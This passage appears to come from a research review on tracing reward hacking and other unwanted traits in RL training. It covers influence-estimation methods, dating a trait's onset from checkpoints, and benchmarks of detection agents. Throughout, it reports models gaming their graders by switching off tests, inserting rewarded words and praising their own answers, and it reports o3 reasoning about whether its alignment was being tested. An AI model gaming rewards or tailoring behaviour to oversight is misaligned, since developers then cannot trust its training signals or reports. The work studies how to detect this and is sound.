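RL-IF beats TracIn on both walking tasks, but its results of 0.19 and 0.22 are low. The ordinary correlations on the same tests were 0.18 and 0.27, so the scores accounted for only about 3% and 7% of the variation in the measured effects. A developer who read only the highest-scoring rollouts would have little assurance that those were the ones that mattered.

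Supporters can reply that the test is unusually hard. Large random subsets are similar, so their true effects differ little, and even an average of 32 retrainings contains noise. Even a perfect estimate would therefore have a correlation below 1. Measuring the same subsets twice would show how high a correlation any method could reach. The FrozenLake result partly supports this reply, because the full estimator did much better in a small environment where the researchers could measure the effects of individual samples using 256 retrainings.

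Adding the sampling channel made almost no difference on the walking tasks, but it raised the average correlation on FrozenLake from 0.46 to 0.69. Liu and colleagues connect this to FrozenLake's higher learning rate and lower curvature, but leave open when the sampling channel becomes dominant. For a self-reinforcing trait such as reward hacking, it would be risky to drop the channel just because it was negligible for simulated walking.

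The short horizon is a more serious problem. Two rounds is very short compared with the example run, where prevalence took about 500 steps to rise from 1% to 38%. Liu and colleagues tested up to five rounds in another experiment, and RL-IF's agreement with retraining declined only slowly, while TracIn's broke down after the first round. But they held the later rollouts fixed in that experiment, which removes the sampling channel.

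A developer could divide a long run into short stretches, score each rollout by how much it had raised the trait by the end of its stretch, and add up the results. This would show which rollouts raised the trait during the run, but it would miss any effect that carries over from one stretch to the next, such as an early hack that made thousands of later hacks possible.

### Filtering as evidence

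Liu and colleagues' second kind of evidence comes from RINSE, a filtering method built on RL-IF. RINSE trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the samples from those rounds, and discards a fixed share, usually 10%, starting with the most harmful. It then retrains from the starting point on the remaining samples. To save computation, it uses only the optimisation channel.

RINSE matched ordinary PPO with 42.8% fewer rollouts on average across six control tasks. On Ant, its best average reward was about 1,643, compared with 862 for IIF and 734 for ordinary training. Looking further ahead helped up to about four or five rounds, and then the benefit levelled off.

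Both groups also tried their filters on a language model, GPT-Neo 2.7B. The model continued short prompts from a dataset of toxic text, and a classifier rewarded continuations it labeled harmless. Hu and colleagues' filter discarded about half the data and needed fewer than half as many rounds to surpass ordinary training. The filter clearly beat ordinary training when its target scored each whole continuation, but with the target from the control tasks, it soon stalled and ended at the same level as ordinary training.

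Liu and colleagues' version of RINSE discarded 10% of the samples and looked two rounds ahead. It reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as IIF. They measured toxicity with a different classifier from the one that gave the reward, in case the model had learned to exploit the reward classifier. At the same level of toxicity, a separate language model scored the RINSE continuations as at least as fluent as the others.

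The scores are probably not just noise, because a random filter doesn't produce such gains. But a filter can work well even when it misjudges many individual samples, as long as the ones it discards are worse on average. Finding where a trait came from requires the highest-ranked samples to be ranked correctly. Neither toxicity experiment tested the scores of individual continuations against the effect of removing them and retraining. The continuations were also only 30 tokens long, and far simpler than a long attempt at a programming task.

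### When thousands of rollouts teach the same thing

The leave-one-out question can have a correct but useless answer. If the model learned to switch off tests from thousands of rollouts, removing any one of them may change nothing, and each would then appear to have had no influence.

Suppose the prevalence at the end of the run depends on the number of rewarded hacks, n, like this:

prevalence = 71% × (1 − e^(−n/500))

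With 5,000 rewarded hacks, prevalence is almost exactly 71%. Removing one hack lowers it by about six millionths of a percentage point. The individual effects of all 5,000 add up to 0.03 percentage points, but removing them all together would eliminate the trait. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that removing one record often changes the final model so little that the randomness of retraining hides the effect, so they mostly tested large subsets.

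One reply is to consider the influence of groups of similar rollouts, such as all the successful hacks from one set of tasks. Nautiyal's experiments show that a group's effect can be clear. In an earlier setup closely matching the main one, some rollouts containing the nonsense word received a bonus reward. Removing all the rollouts that received the bonus and retraining lowered the share of test prompts that produced the word by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. But these results came from retraining, and adding up influence estimates for individual rollouts would have given a different answer if the effect had levelled off as in the formula.

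A better reply is to measure the target earlier. After 100 rewarded hacks, the formula gives a prevalence of 12.9%, and removing one hack lowers it by about 0.12 percentage points. The 100 individual effects add up to 11.6 points, which is close to the true total. So the estimates could still be informative about what raised the trait while it was still rising. The developer would need to know roughly when it rose, which they can learn by testing the checkpoints.

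Supporters could also give up the leave-one-out question and use TracIn's sum, which divides the change that actually occurred among the samples that contributed to it. This avoids the redundancy problem, because an early hack still gets credit even if a later one would have had the same effect. But Hu and colleagues say that their framework, which uses TracIn, lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation. If the main objection to a date is that it isn't a cause, a score that only records which way each rollout pushed the model doesn't fully meet that objection either.

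### Evidence from language models

No published work appears to apply influence estimates to reward hacking in language models. In one of the nearest studies, Deng and colleagues identify prompts likely to start the spread of reward hacking, but they do this by simulating training. Another, *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), uses gradients to select useful training data for language models, but it scores prompts instead of rollouts.

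Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score each rollout by whether its gradient agrees with the gradient of reasoning that people preferred, and discard rollouts with negative scores. They report that this filtering reduces unfaithful reasoning, where a model reaches the right answer by a flawed route. Such reasoning resembles some reward hacks, but the paper's aim was to improve training, and it didn't trace an unwanted trait back to its source.

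The closest test of tracing is Nautiyal's, and its results are discouraging. In the main setup, the bonus reward applied only during the first 200 of 1,000 steps, so Nautiyal knew which rollouts the methods should find. About 38% to 42% of the rollouts that the gradient methods ranked highest were among these, compared with about 9% by chance. Ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, without any target, did about as well. Most groups without a bonus had identical rewards and so produced no gradient, which means the methods had mainly detected which steps had a gradient at all.

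Those rankings gave every rollout in a step the same score. Nautiyal therefore also scored individual answers from a checkpoint at step 100, and measured how often an answer containing the word ranked above one without it from the same group. Guessing would give 50%. After Nautiyal corrected for each answer's fluency, the rates for the three runs were 49%, 62% and 63%. When Nautiyal generated new answers from the second run's checkpoint, that run's rate fell from 62% to 53%.

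Supporters can respond that Nautiyal tested TracIn and related methods on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and didn't test RL-IF. The logs stored only hashes of the rollouts, short codes from which nobody can recover the text, so the individual scores came from newly generated answers instead of the ones that had trained the model. The gradient of the nonsense word itself did align with the right target in all three runs, which suggests that scoring only the relevant part of an answer could work better than scoring all of it. For a long programming answer, that might mean scoring only the lines that switch off the tests.

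The planted word was also easy to find without influence estimates. Searching for it and accounting for the advantage nearly reproduced the correct list, and the same would probably work for a hack that always adds a recognisable line of code. Influence estimates would be most valuable for traits whose causes look nothing like the trait, but Nautiyal's experiment didn't include such a trait.

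## The case that many traits have no single onset

Testing checkpoints gives a date for when a trait appeared, and influence estimates work best when the developer already has that date. Both methods rely on the assumption that the trait appeared during a limited stretch of training. Critics reply that many traits did not, so the date depends mostly on the threshold for counting a trait as present.

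### A slow climb

Take the model that learned to switch off tests, with the same 1,000 steps and 1,024 rollouts per step, but let the habit grow at a nearly constant pace:

| Step | 0 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in the earlier example | 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 38% | 71% |
| Prevalence in the slow example | 1% | 9% | 18% | 27% | 36% |

Drawing straight lines between the scores of the tested checkpoints gives an onset for any threshold. In the earlier example, the lines also connect the extra checkpoints that the halving search tested.

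| Threshold | Onset in the earlier example | Onset in the slow example |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | step 513 | step 125 |
| 20% | step 665 | step 556 |
| 30% | step 717 | step 833 |

In the earlier example, three quite different thresholds give dates within about 200 steps of each other. In the slow example, the dates span about 700 steps, which contain roughly 725,000 of the run's million or so rollouts. Nothing about the model makes 20% a better threshold than 5% or 30%.

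Sampling error also shifts the estimated onset further when prevalence rises slowly. Here it rises by 35 points in 1,000 steps, or 0.035 points a step, so an error of 4 points moves the onset by about 114 steps, compared with 29 in the earlier example. Since the error can go either way, the onset could fall in any of about nine 25-step windows.

The halving search returns a 25-step window however slowly the curve rises, so its result does not show whether the rise was gradual. The true prevalence at step 500 is 18%, but a test with 400 answers would measure 20% or more about one time in six, which would send the search into the wrong quarter of the run. The true prevalence differs by only about 0.9 points between neighbouring checkpoints. With 400 answers at each, the later checkpoint would show a lower prevalence than the earlier one more than a third of the time. Reducing the 95% margin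 to the size of the difference would take around 16,000 answers per checkpoint.

In the slow example, the trait rises at a roughly even rate, so no window would stand out even if it were measured perfectly. Steps 500 to 750 contain about a quarter of the rise, like any other quarter of the run, whereas in the earlier example they contained nearly half. A 25-step window is 2.5% of the run and contains about 2.5% of the rise.

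Reading such a window can still be useful. If a grader slightly favoured skipped tests throughout the run, that preference would be visible in this window as in any other. But the developer might also find something local, such as a new batch of tasks that arrived at step 560, and mistake it for the cause. They would have to read another part of the run to discover that the trait had been rising just as fast without those tasks.

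### How OpenAI found the goblins

OpenAI's goblin investigation is a real example of this. The company writes that its models' habit of mentioning goblins "crept in subtly" over several generations. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

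OpenAI did not find these levels especially alarming at the time, and it acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. If we dated each word's onset to the first release in which its use at least doubled, "goblin" would date to GPT-5.1 and "gremlin" to a later model, even though the same reward reinforced both.

The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Based on the shares it reports, responses with the Nerdy personality averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as responses without it.

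The company then used Codex, its programming agent, to compare rollouts with and without the words across the reward signals, and traced the habit to the Nerdy reward. It did not need to know the training step at which the goblins first appeared.

It also tracked mention rates over training, but only to find out why goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt. The rates rose by a similar relative amount with and without the prompt, which suggested that the habit had spread from one setting to the other.

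Curves like these are hard to date. Suppose mentions triple in both settings, from 1% to 3% of answers with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. A fixed threshold of 2% gives an onset only with the prompt, while a threshold of twice the starting level gives the same onset in both settings. A developer who used the fixed threshold might conclude that the habit had not spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded, but OpenAI found that it had.

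The habit also seems to have had more than one source, because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training examples, and some of them contained it. The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI therefore removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered examples containing creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress the mentions.

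Finding an onset in any one of these runs would have dated only one episode in the trait's longer history. The case shows that a developer can find a trait's source without a date if they know which words to look for and have logged the reward signals separately. It doesn't prove that a search for the window in which the trait appeared would have failed, since OpenAI doesn't report trying one.

### Rises that are slow, uneven or repeated

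A group at EleutherAI tried to observe reward hacking emerging during reinforcement learning but had trouble getting it to happen. The group's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. For each type, one checker has a flaw that the model can exploit and that a second, secure checker lacks. The group measures hacking by the difference between the two scores, which it calls the reward gap. In the example run it published, the gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward.

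The group varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts the model had at a problem. Its Qwen 3 models still learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

Many of the apparent hacks counted in the reward gap were honest solutions with bugs that the flawed checker's weak tests missed, so a threshold on the gap could date a change in the number of buggy solutions. These runs are also weak evidence about traits that end up common, because hacking never became common in them. The slow growth may also be specific to the models. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, a model from OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS family exploited unfamiliar flaws in about 25% of cases without being asked to, while the larger Qwen model did so in under 5%.

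A large commercial run provides better evidence of gradual growth. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of the reinforcement learning behind o3, before any safety training. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning about how someone might be grading or monitoring the model, when that goes beyond what the scenario mentions. In one test, which pressures the model to falsify a log of measurements, the share of answers with such reasoning "steadily increases" over training. The reasoning did not get much longer over the same period, so length doesn't explain the increase.

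They also counted how often the model said its alignment was being tested. This rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. A threshold of 10% would therefore give an onset on the alignment tests but none on the capability tests.

The meaning of the model's words also changed. Early in the run, the model rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more, and more often to mean oversight from outside the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice this. A developer who drew up a word list from early rollouts would miss much of the later metagaming, while one who used late rollouts would also count early uses that meant something else. Either list could distort the shape of the curve, and collecting more answers wouldn't correct it.

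*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports a similar upward trend over four checkpoints of the same run. The model's tendency to side with the grader rose almost without interruption on two of the four main programming evaluations. On the other two, the rise was smaller and the evidence mixed. Four checkpoints are too few to distinguish a steady rise from a jump between two of them, so this result is compatible with either view.

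Other traits change quickly but more than once. In Wu and Tang's experiment, test-rewriting faded after about step 10 and returned around step 25 in a form that worked. That left most of the 200-step run for the working method to spread. When Wu and Tang later gave the trained models access to the tests on new problems, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%. Versions of the two models trained without access to the tests hacked 2.5% and 1.9% of the time.

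Training clearly had a large effect, but the start of hacking could reasonably be placed at step 0, when the model was already trying to hack, or at about step 25, when it began to succeed. The later rise also seems to have come partly from the retreat before it, when honest attempts earned little reward. At 256 rollouts per step, the first 25 steps contain only 6,400 rollouts, so a developer could sample all of them and wouldn't need to choose between the two steps.

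### When the measure creates the jump

A steep curve doesn't settle the matter either, because the scoring can make a gradual change look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about model size. Other researchers had reported abilities that were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues blamed the measures, many of which give no credit unless the whole answer is right. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, then, treating the tokens as independent,

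share of fully correct answers ≈ pᴸ

The same arithmetic applies to a hack that works only if the model gets ten separate parts right. Suppose its success rate on each part rises by ten points every 250 steps:

| Step | 0 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each part is right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| The whole hack works | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

About 24 of the 35 points come in the last quarter of the run, although the model's underlying skill improved at the same pace throughout. A threshold of 20% puts the onset around step 878, but the skill did not change unusually there. Small samples make the onset look even more sudden. A test of 400 answers from the starting model would find no successful hack about two times in three, so the hack would seem to have first appeared during training.

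Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they scored the same outputs by roughly how many tokens were wrong, instead of by accuracy, the sudden improvement became smooth. After generating more test data, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also reviewed claims of sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the claims relied on one of two measures, both of which mark an answer as simply right or wrong. Finally, they deliberately produced sudden "abilities" in image models by choosing suitable measures.

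Dating a trait's onset involves two such cut-offs. The classifier first labels each answer as showing the trait or not, and the developer then decides whether the share of answers showing it is high enough to say the trait has appeared.

The choice of prompts also affects how sudden a change looks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a binary measure as the probability that an underlying score exceeds a cut-off. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve whose average rises by 1 point per checkpoint, from 2 points below the cut-off to 2 points above it. If the standard deviation is 1, the share above the cut-off goes from 2% to 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. If it is 0.25, the share is almost exactly zero at the first two checkpoints, 50% at the third, and almost exactly 100% after that. Test prompts that closely resemble one another could produce the second pattern, because the model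 would start to show the trait on nearly all of them at once. A more varied set could make the same change look gradual.

Even with the counts settled, the scale of the chart affects where the change looks largest. Højmark and colleagues report differences in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, the largest increase in percentage points took the exploit rate from 6.6% to 35%, a rise of 2.0 in log-odds. Between the first two checkpoints, the rate rose from 0.03% to 0.3%, which would be barely visible on a chart of percentages but is a rise of 2.3 in log-odds. The 0.03% figure is based on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, so the comparison is rough. Still, "the period when the trait changed most" could mean either interval.

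Later work only partly accepts this argument. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examines checkpoints saved during training. On two collections of exam questions, it measures performance by the probability the model gives to the correct choice, and by the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities, instead of by accuracy. Performance still turned upwards once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. A trait with such a turning point would have a real beginning, even if it then grew slowly. But the turning point is a level of loss, and loss often falls slowly late in training, so passing it could take many steps.

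Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute many jumps to chance differences between training runs. On some tasks, models trained with different random seeds split into a group that does well and a group that does badly. As models get larger, the odds of being in the better group change gradually, but one series of models may jump while another improves smoothly. This held even with continuous measures. Averaging several runs could therefore hide a jump that happened at a different time in each, so a developer should date a trait from the curve of the run in question.

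*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses continuous measures and still finds discontinuous behaviour. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

Most of this debate concerns model size and useful abilities, so it isn't evidence of how often unwanted traits appear suddenly in reinforcement learning. But it does point to one way to check whether a jump is real, which is to compare the probability of the model's own hacking answers with the count of successful hacks. If the probability rises smoothly while the count jumps, the scoring probably created the jump. If both change abruptly at the same checkpoint, a real change in the model is much more likely.

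### Reporting a curve and comparing sources

Defenders of checkpoint testing can accept nearly all of this argument, because the objection is to giving a single onset date, and the checkpoint tests themselves revealed the slow climb. Five coarse tests are enough to distinguish the two example runs. If the trait climbs slowly, the developer should stop halving the search interval and report the whole curve with its margins of error, along with the range of onsets that different thresholds produce.

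Some researchers who need a single onset date already consider a range of candidates. Wang and colleagues compute an onset for each of 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most frequent result. Each pair has one threshold for the gap between proxy and clean reward and one for the shortcut behaviour. If they also published the spread of the 12 results, readers could see how much the date depends on the thresholds. Deng and colleagues go further and predict a distribution of onset times.

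Before concluding that a trait has no onset, the developer should also split the curve by type of task. Suppose the prompts come equally from four types, and prevalence jumps from 1% to 36% on a different type in each quarter of the run. The overall figures at the start and after each quarter would be 1%, 9.75%, 18.5%, 27.25% and 36%. With 400 answers per checkpoint, the developer could not distinguish this curve from the slow example, even though each type would have a clear onset window. A search on the overall figure with a 20% threshold would find only the third window.

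*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends this kind of split because the overall score can look flat and then suddenly rise if a model gets worse on easy examples while improving on hard ones.

If the trait climbs slowly on every type of task, the developer can read rollouts sampled from the whole rise. One 25-step window contains 1,600 groups of sixteen rollouts. For the same amount of reading, the developer could take 40 groups from each of the run's forty 25-step intervals. A cause that was present throughout should turn up in most of the intervals, unlike a local coincidence.

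A program can compare the logged scores without anyone reading the rollouts, so this comparison can be much larger. Suppose the tasks come from 20 equally large sources, and each group yields one comparison between an answer with the trait and one without it. One window then gives 80 comparisons per source, enough to estimate how often the grader prefers the trait with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The whole run gives 3,200 per source, which reduces the margin to about 1.7 points. If one source's grader prefers the trait in 55% of comparisons and the others have no preference, the difference would show up in the full run but probably not in a single window. A small, constant preference like this could also cause a slow climb.

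This reply loses much of the advantage of searching for a window, since it no longer cuts a million rollouts down to tens of thousands. It also works only where the trait itself affects the score. Part of GPT-5.5's goblin habit apparently came from example answers written by earlier models, and comparing rewards within GPT-5.5's own run could not have revealed that.

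## How accurately an onset can be located

To check whether a search has found the right date, researchers need a run whose onset they already know. Wang and colleagues built the CHERRL environment to provide such runs. They plant a flaw in the grader and record how much reward the model gets from exploiting it. They give the training logs, without that record, to automated detectors and compare the detectors' dates with their own.

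### Planting the flaw

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about four billion parameters. The prompts came from one of two datasets: VerInstruct, where the model has to follow instructions, and HealthBench, where it answers health questions. A larger language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, which gave the clean reward. A second grader looked for one planted feature, and any answer with that feature earned a bonus:

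proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, otherwise 0)

The four features were particular words, a fixed format, well-wishing phrases, and praise of the answer itself. Planting each feature in each dataset gave eight runs. The model learned to exploit the bonus in all of them except well-wishing phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model wrote these too rarely on those tasks to learn that they earned the bonus.

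Exploiting a bonus could substantially lower the model's HealthBench score. The model scored 42.8 before training. Training without any bonus raised this to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The final scores with the other two bonuses that the model exploited on HealthBench were 43.2 and 44.4.

### Defining the right answer

The bonus from a planted flaw is available from the first step, but the model learns to collect it gradually, so planting the flaw does not establish when the trait began. Wang and colleagues therefore had to define the onset, using two measures.

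One measure is the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean reward. This gap equals 0.5 times the share of answers that earned the bonus, because the clean reward cancels out. The three gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 therefore correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of answers earning the bonus. The other measure is calculated only on answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. It is the share of those answers that match a set of text patterns for the planted feature, and its four thresholds are 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%.

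Wang and colleagues smooth both measures over five steps, then find the first step at which both meet their thresholds for each of the 12 pairs. They take the most frequent result as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest results as the ends of an interval around it.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Reference onset | Interval | Width in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Well-wishing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
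| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |

In four of the six runs, the choice of threshold changes the onset date by 14 steps or fewer. This is some evidence that onset dates don't depend mostly on the threshold, at least for a simple shortcut that earns a large, fixed bonus. In the HealthBench run with particular words, prevalence rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111, so almost any threshold would give a similar date.

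Prevalence climbed slowly in the format run, reaching 20% at step 171, 25% at step 224 and 30% at step 311. A developer who used a 20% threshold on prevalence alone would date the onset 130 steps before the start of the published interval, because that interval also requires a large enough reward gap. The intervals therefore show how much the date depends on the thresholds Wang and colleagues tried, and a different pair of measures could widen them.

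The climb was probably slow because the model had to learn to write the fixed format as well as learn that the format earned reward. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model directly for each feature, it produced the fixed format in only 66% of 300 attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

To test whether people can recognise the shortcuts reliably, five of the paper's authors labelled 120 answers from four of the runs. The answers came from before, around and after the reference onsets, in random order, and the labellers did not see the training step or the reward. They marked the shortcut in each answer as absent, emerging or dominant. On average, two labellers agreed on 85.1% of the answers, and all five agreed on 85 of the 120. Only one answer received both "absent" and "dominant" labels.

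This shows that the labels are consistent, at least among people who designed the experiment. But the labellers judged individual answers, so their agreement doesn't confirm that step 301 is a better date than step 171. Wang and colleagues describe the dates as operational references and warn against treating them as absolute truth.

### Why some shortcuts appeared earlier

The onsets range from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues link this timing to how often each feature accompanied good answers early in training. They measured the association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio:

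odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

An answer counts as successful if its clean reward is above 0.5. Suppose a feature appears in 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones. The odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 and 0.17 / 0.83 = 0.205, so the odds ratio is about 0.54. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

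Self-praise had the lowest ratio on both datasets, 0.53 on VerInstruct and 0.57 on HealthBench, and it appeared last on both. The ratio was 0.86 for the fixed format and 1.02 for well-wishing phrases. For particular words, it was 1.09 on VerInstruct and 0.91 on HealthBench. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between the ratio and the onset was −0.83, so traits more closely associated with success tended to appear earlier.

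A plausible reason is that GRPO makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely. A feature that often appears in good answers therefore spreads with them, even while its own bonus has little effect, whereas one that usually appears in bad answers needs enough bonus to offset their lower clean reward.

Six runs is a small sample, and the odds ratio is not the only influence on onset. When Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus for particular words on HealthBench, the onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. The odds ratios in those runs were 0.79, 0.91 and 0.87, so the run with the earliest onset did not have the highest ratio. A developer would also struggle to use the ratio as a warning, because calculating it requires a clean measure of success.

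### Searching the logs for the date

Wang and colleagues gave the detectors a log of each of the six runs, containing the training step, prompt, answer and total score for each rollout, along with the grading criteria. They withheld the clean reward, the bonus, the text patterns and the reference dates. A detector therefore had to identify what the model was exploiting before it could date the onset.

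The paper's detector is a language-model agent with tools for reading answers from any step, checking for signs of known kinds of reward hacking, running Python code and tracking its hypotheses. It decides where to look next, and it can finish without reporting a hack. The paper compares it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, running on four models.

They also tested two fixed monitors. In each, a language model without tools reads three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, including the reasoning before each answer. One monitor also sees the scores.

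| Detector | Total distance from reference onsets | Total distance outside intervals | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
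| Fixed monitor | 217 over three runs | 172 over three runs | 3 |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 300 over three runs | 255 over three runs | 3 |

For comparison, choosing the same step for every run would give a total error of at least 964 steps. The best agent was off by 20 steps per run on average and cost about five cents a run. Its average error is slightly smaller than the 25-step window in the example of the model that switches off tests.

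The best agent's errors totaled 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run. The agent put that run's onset at step 383, which is well inside the interval of 301 to 443 but far from the reference onset at step 301. Its average error on the other five runs was under 8 steps.

Wang and colleagues credit the design of their agent for much of this accuracy, because Claude Code did worse with the same Qwen3.5-plus model. This evidence is thin, because the whole difference comes from the VerInstruct run with particular words, where their agent was 16 steps late and Claude Code was 104 steps late. On the other five runs, Claude Code was slightly closer to the reference onsets, with a total error of 94 steps against their agent's 104, although its estimates fell further outside the intervals, by 21 steps against 11.

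Claude Code's two largest errors seem to come from detecting a different change from the one being dated. With Haiku, it put the HealthBench self-praise onset 302 steps early, at step 158, and cited growing answer length. With Opus, it put the format onset 180 steps early, at step 121, and cited padding with headings and other markup. Answer length and padding may both have been increasing at those steps.

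Repeating the search would not have exposed Opus's mistake. Wang and colleagues compared the stability of detectors over four of the runs, including the format run, and Opus's predictions were the most consistent. Its repeated dates typically varied by only 6 or 7 steps.

The fixed monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. If a shortcut appears in 20% of answers, three examples from a step have only a 49% chance of including it. Even when the examples do include it, an invitation to "feel free" to ask more questions looks normal at the end of a health answer. The monitor that was given the scores missed the same runs and had larger errors on the others.

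### Where the successful searches looked

Two searches of the VerInstruct log for particular words show that the accuracy of an onset estimate depends heavily on where an agent looks. The grader in this run favoured "empower" and related words. One agent noticed these words, measured how common they were in high-scoring answers across the run, and then sampled closely around the point where they became more common. This bracket-and-shrink search gave an onset of step 115, one step before the reference onset of 116.

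The agent that reported step 631, the end of the run, searched the same log with the same tools but never measured how the trait rose between the first and last checkpoints. Wang and colleagues ran this search during development with a different model, so it doesn't count towards the results in the table. They warn that an agent can be confident in an answer this wrong, so the steps in between still need to be checked however confident the agent says it is.

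Bracket-and-shrink also worked for self-praise, although no single word identifies it. For this trait, the agent relied more on reading high-scoring answers and refining its description of the habit. It reported an onset at step 480, and the reference onset was step 478.

Wang and colleagues limited their agent's tool use and found that the amount of searching it needed varied from run to run. With very small limits, the agent placed the onsets of self-praise on VerInstruct and well-wishing phrases on HealthBench near the end of training, much as the failed search had. With a moderate limit, it placed both close to the reference dates. The "empower" run needed a larger limit because the words were already present at a low level before they became dominant.

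More searching did not always help. In the HealthBench run with particular words, some intermediate limits produced dates too early, perhaps because the agent confused the planted phrase with a general drift towards longer or friendlier answers. In the format run, the smallest limit mostly produced no report. Larger limits gave dates inside the interval, but often late in it, because the agent preferred a step with strong evidence to the first step that crossed a threshold. A developer who wants to read the rollouts that started a habit should therefore also look at steps before the reported date.

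### A good date with the wrong explanation

The detectors' output also included a guess at which mechanism the model was exploiting. Wang and colleagues didn't score these guesses, but comparing them with the planted features shows that a detector can locate the onset correctly and still misidentify the mechanism.

On the HealthBench self-praise run, the detection agent with Qwen3.5-397B reported step 459, one step from the reference onset, but misidentified the hack as a "format template". Claude Code with Haiku placed the onset in the "empower" run at step 150, inside the interval, but misidentified the trait as "length optimization". Claude Code with Sonnet, by contrast, correctly identified the "empower" words but placed their onset 102 steps late.

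Several features of the answers can change at once. A model that adds a paragraph praising its own answer also makes the answer longer and more regular in structure. Any of these changes can be used to date the onset, but only one of them earns the bonus. A developer who believed the "length optimization" label might penalize long answers, and the model could then write shorter answers full of the word "empower".

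An agent can mislabel a hack but cite evidence that identifies it correctly. In the HealthBench run where the grader favoured particular words, the best agent called the hack "length inflation" but cited the "feel free" pattern that the grader was rewarding. A developer can check the label by reading the cited answers, then comparing scores for answers of similar length with and without the phrase. If answers with the phrase still score higher, length alone can't explain the reward.

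*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in single failed attempts at programming tasks. Four language models read the attempts and marked the first mistake in each. The researchers then restarted the programming agent from different points in the same attempts and measured how often it could still succeed. The chance of success did not drop at 66% of the marked steps. The models named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. The study examined individual attempts, not training runs, but it shows how easily a reader can mistake another step for the origin of a failure.

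### Other tests against a known answer

No other published study appears to score a search for the onset of reward hacking against a known date in this way. Deng and colleagues also compare onset dates with real runs, but they forecast the dates before training begins.

The nearest equivalent comes from image models. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) trained encoders on synthetic images generated from three known factors. An encoder turns an image into a list of numerical features, and Kakati measured how well the factors could be recovered from those features at each checkpoint. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, recovery improved and then fell abruptly, so the onset of each decline was known.

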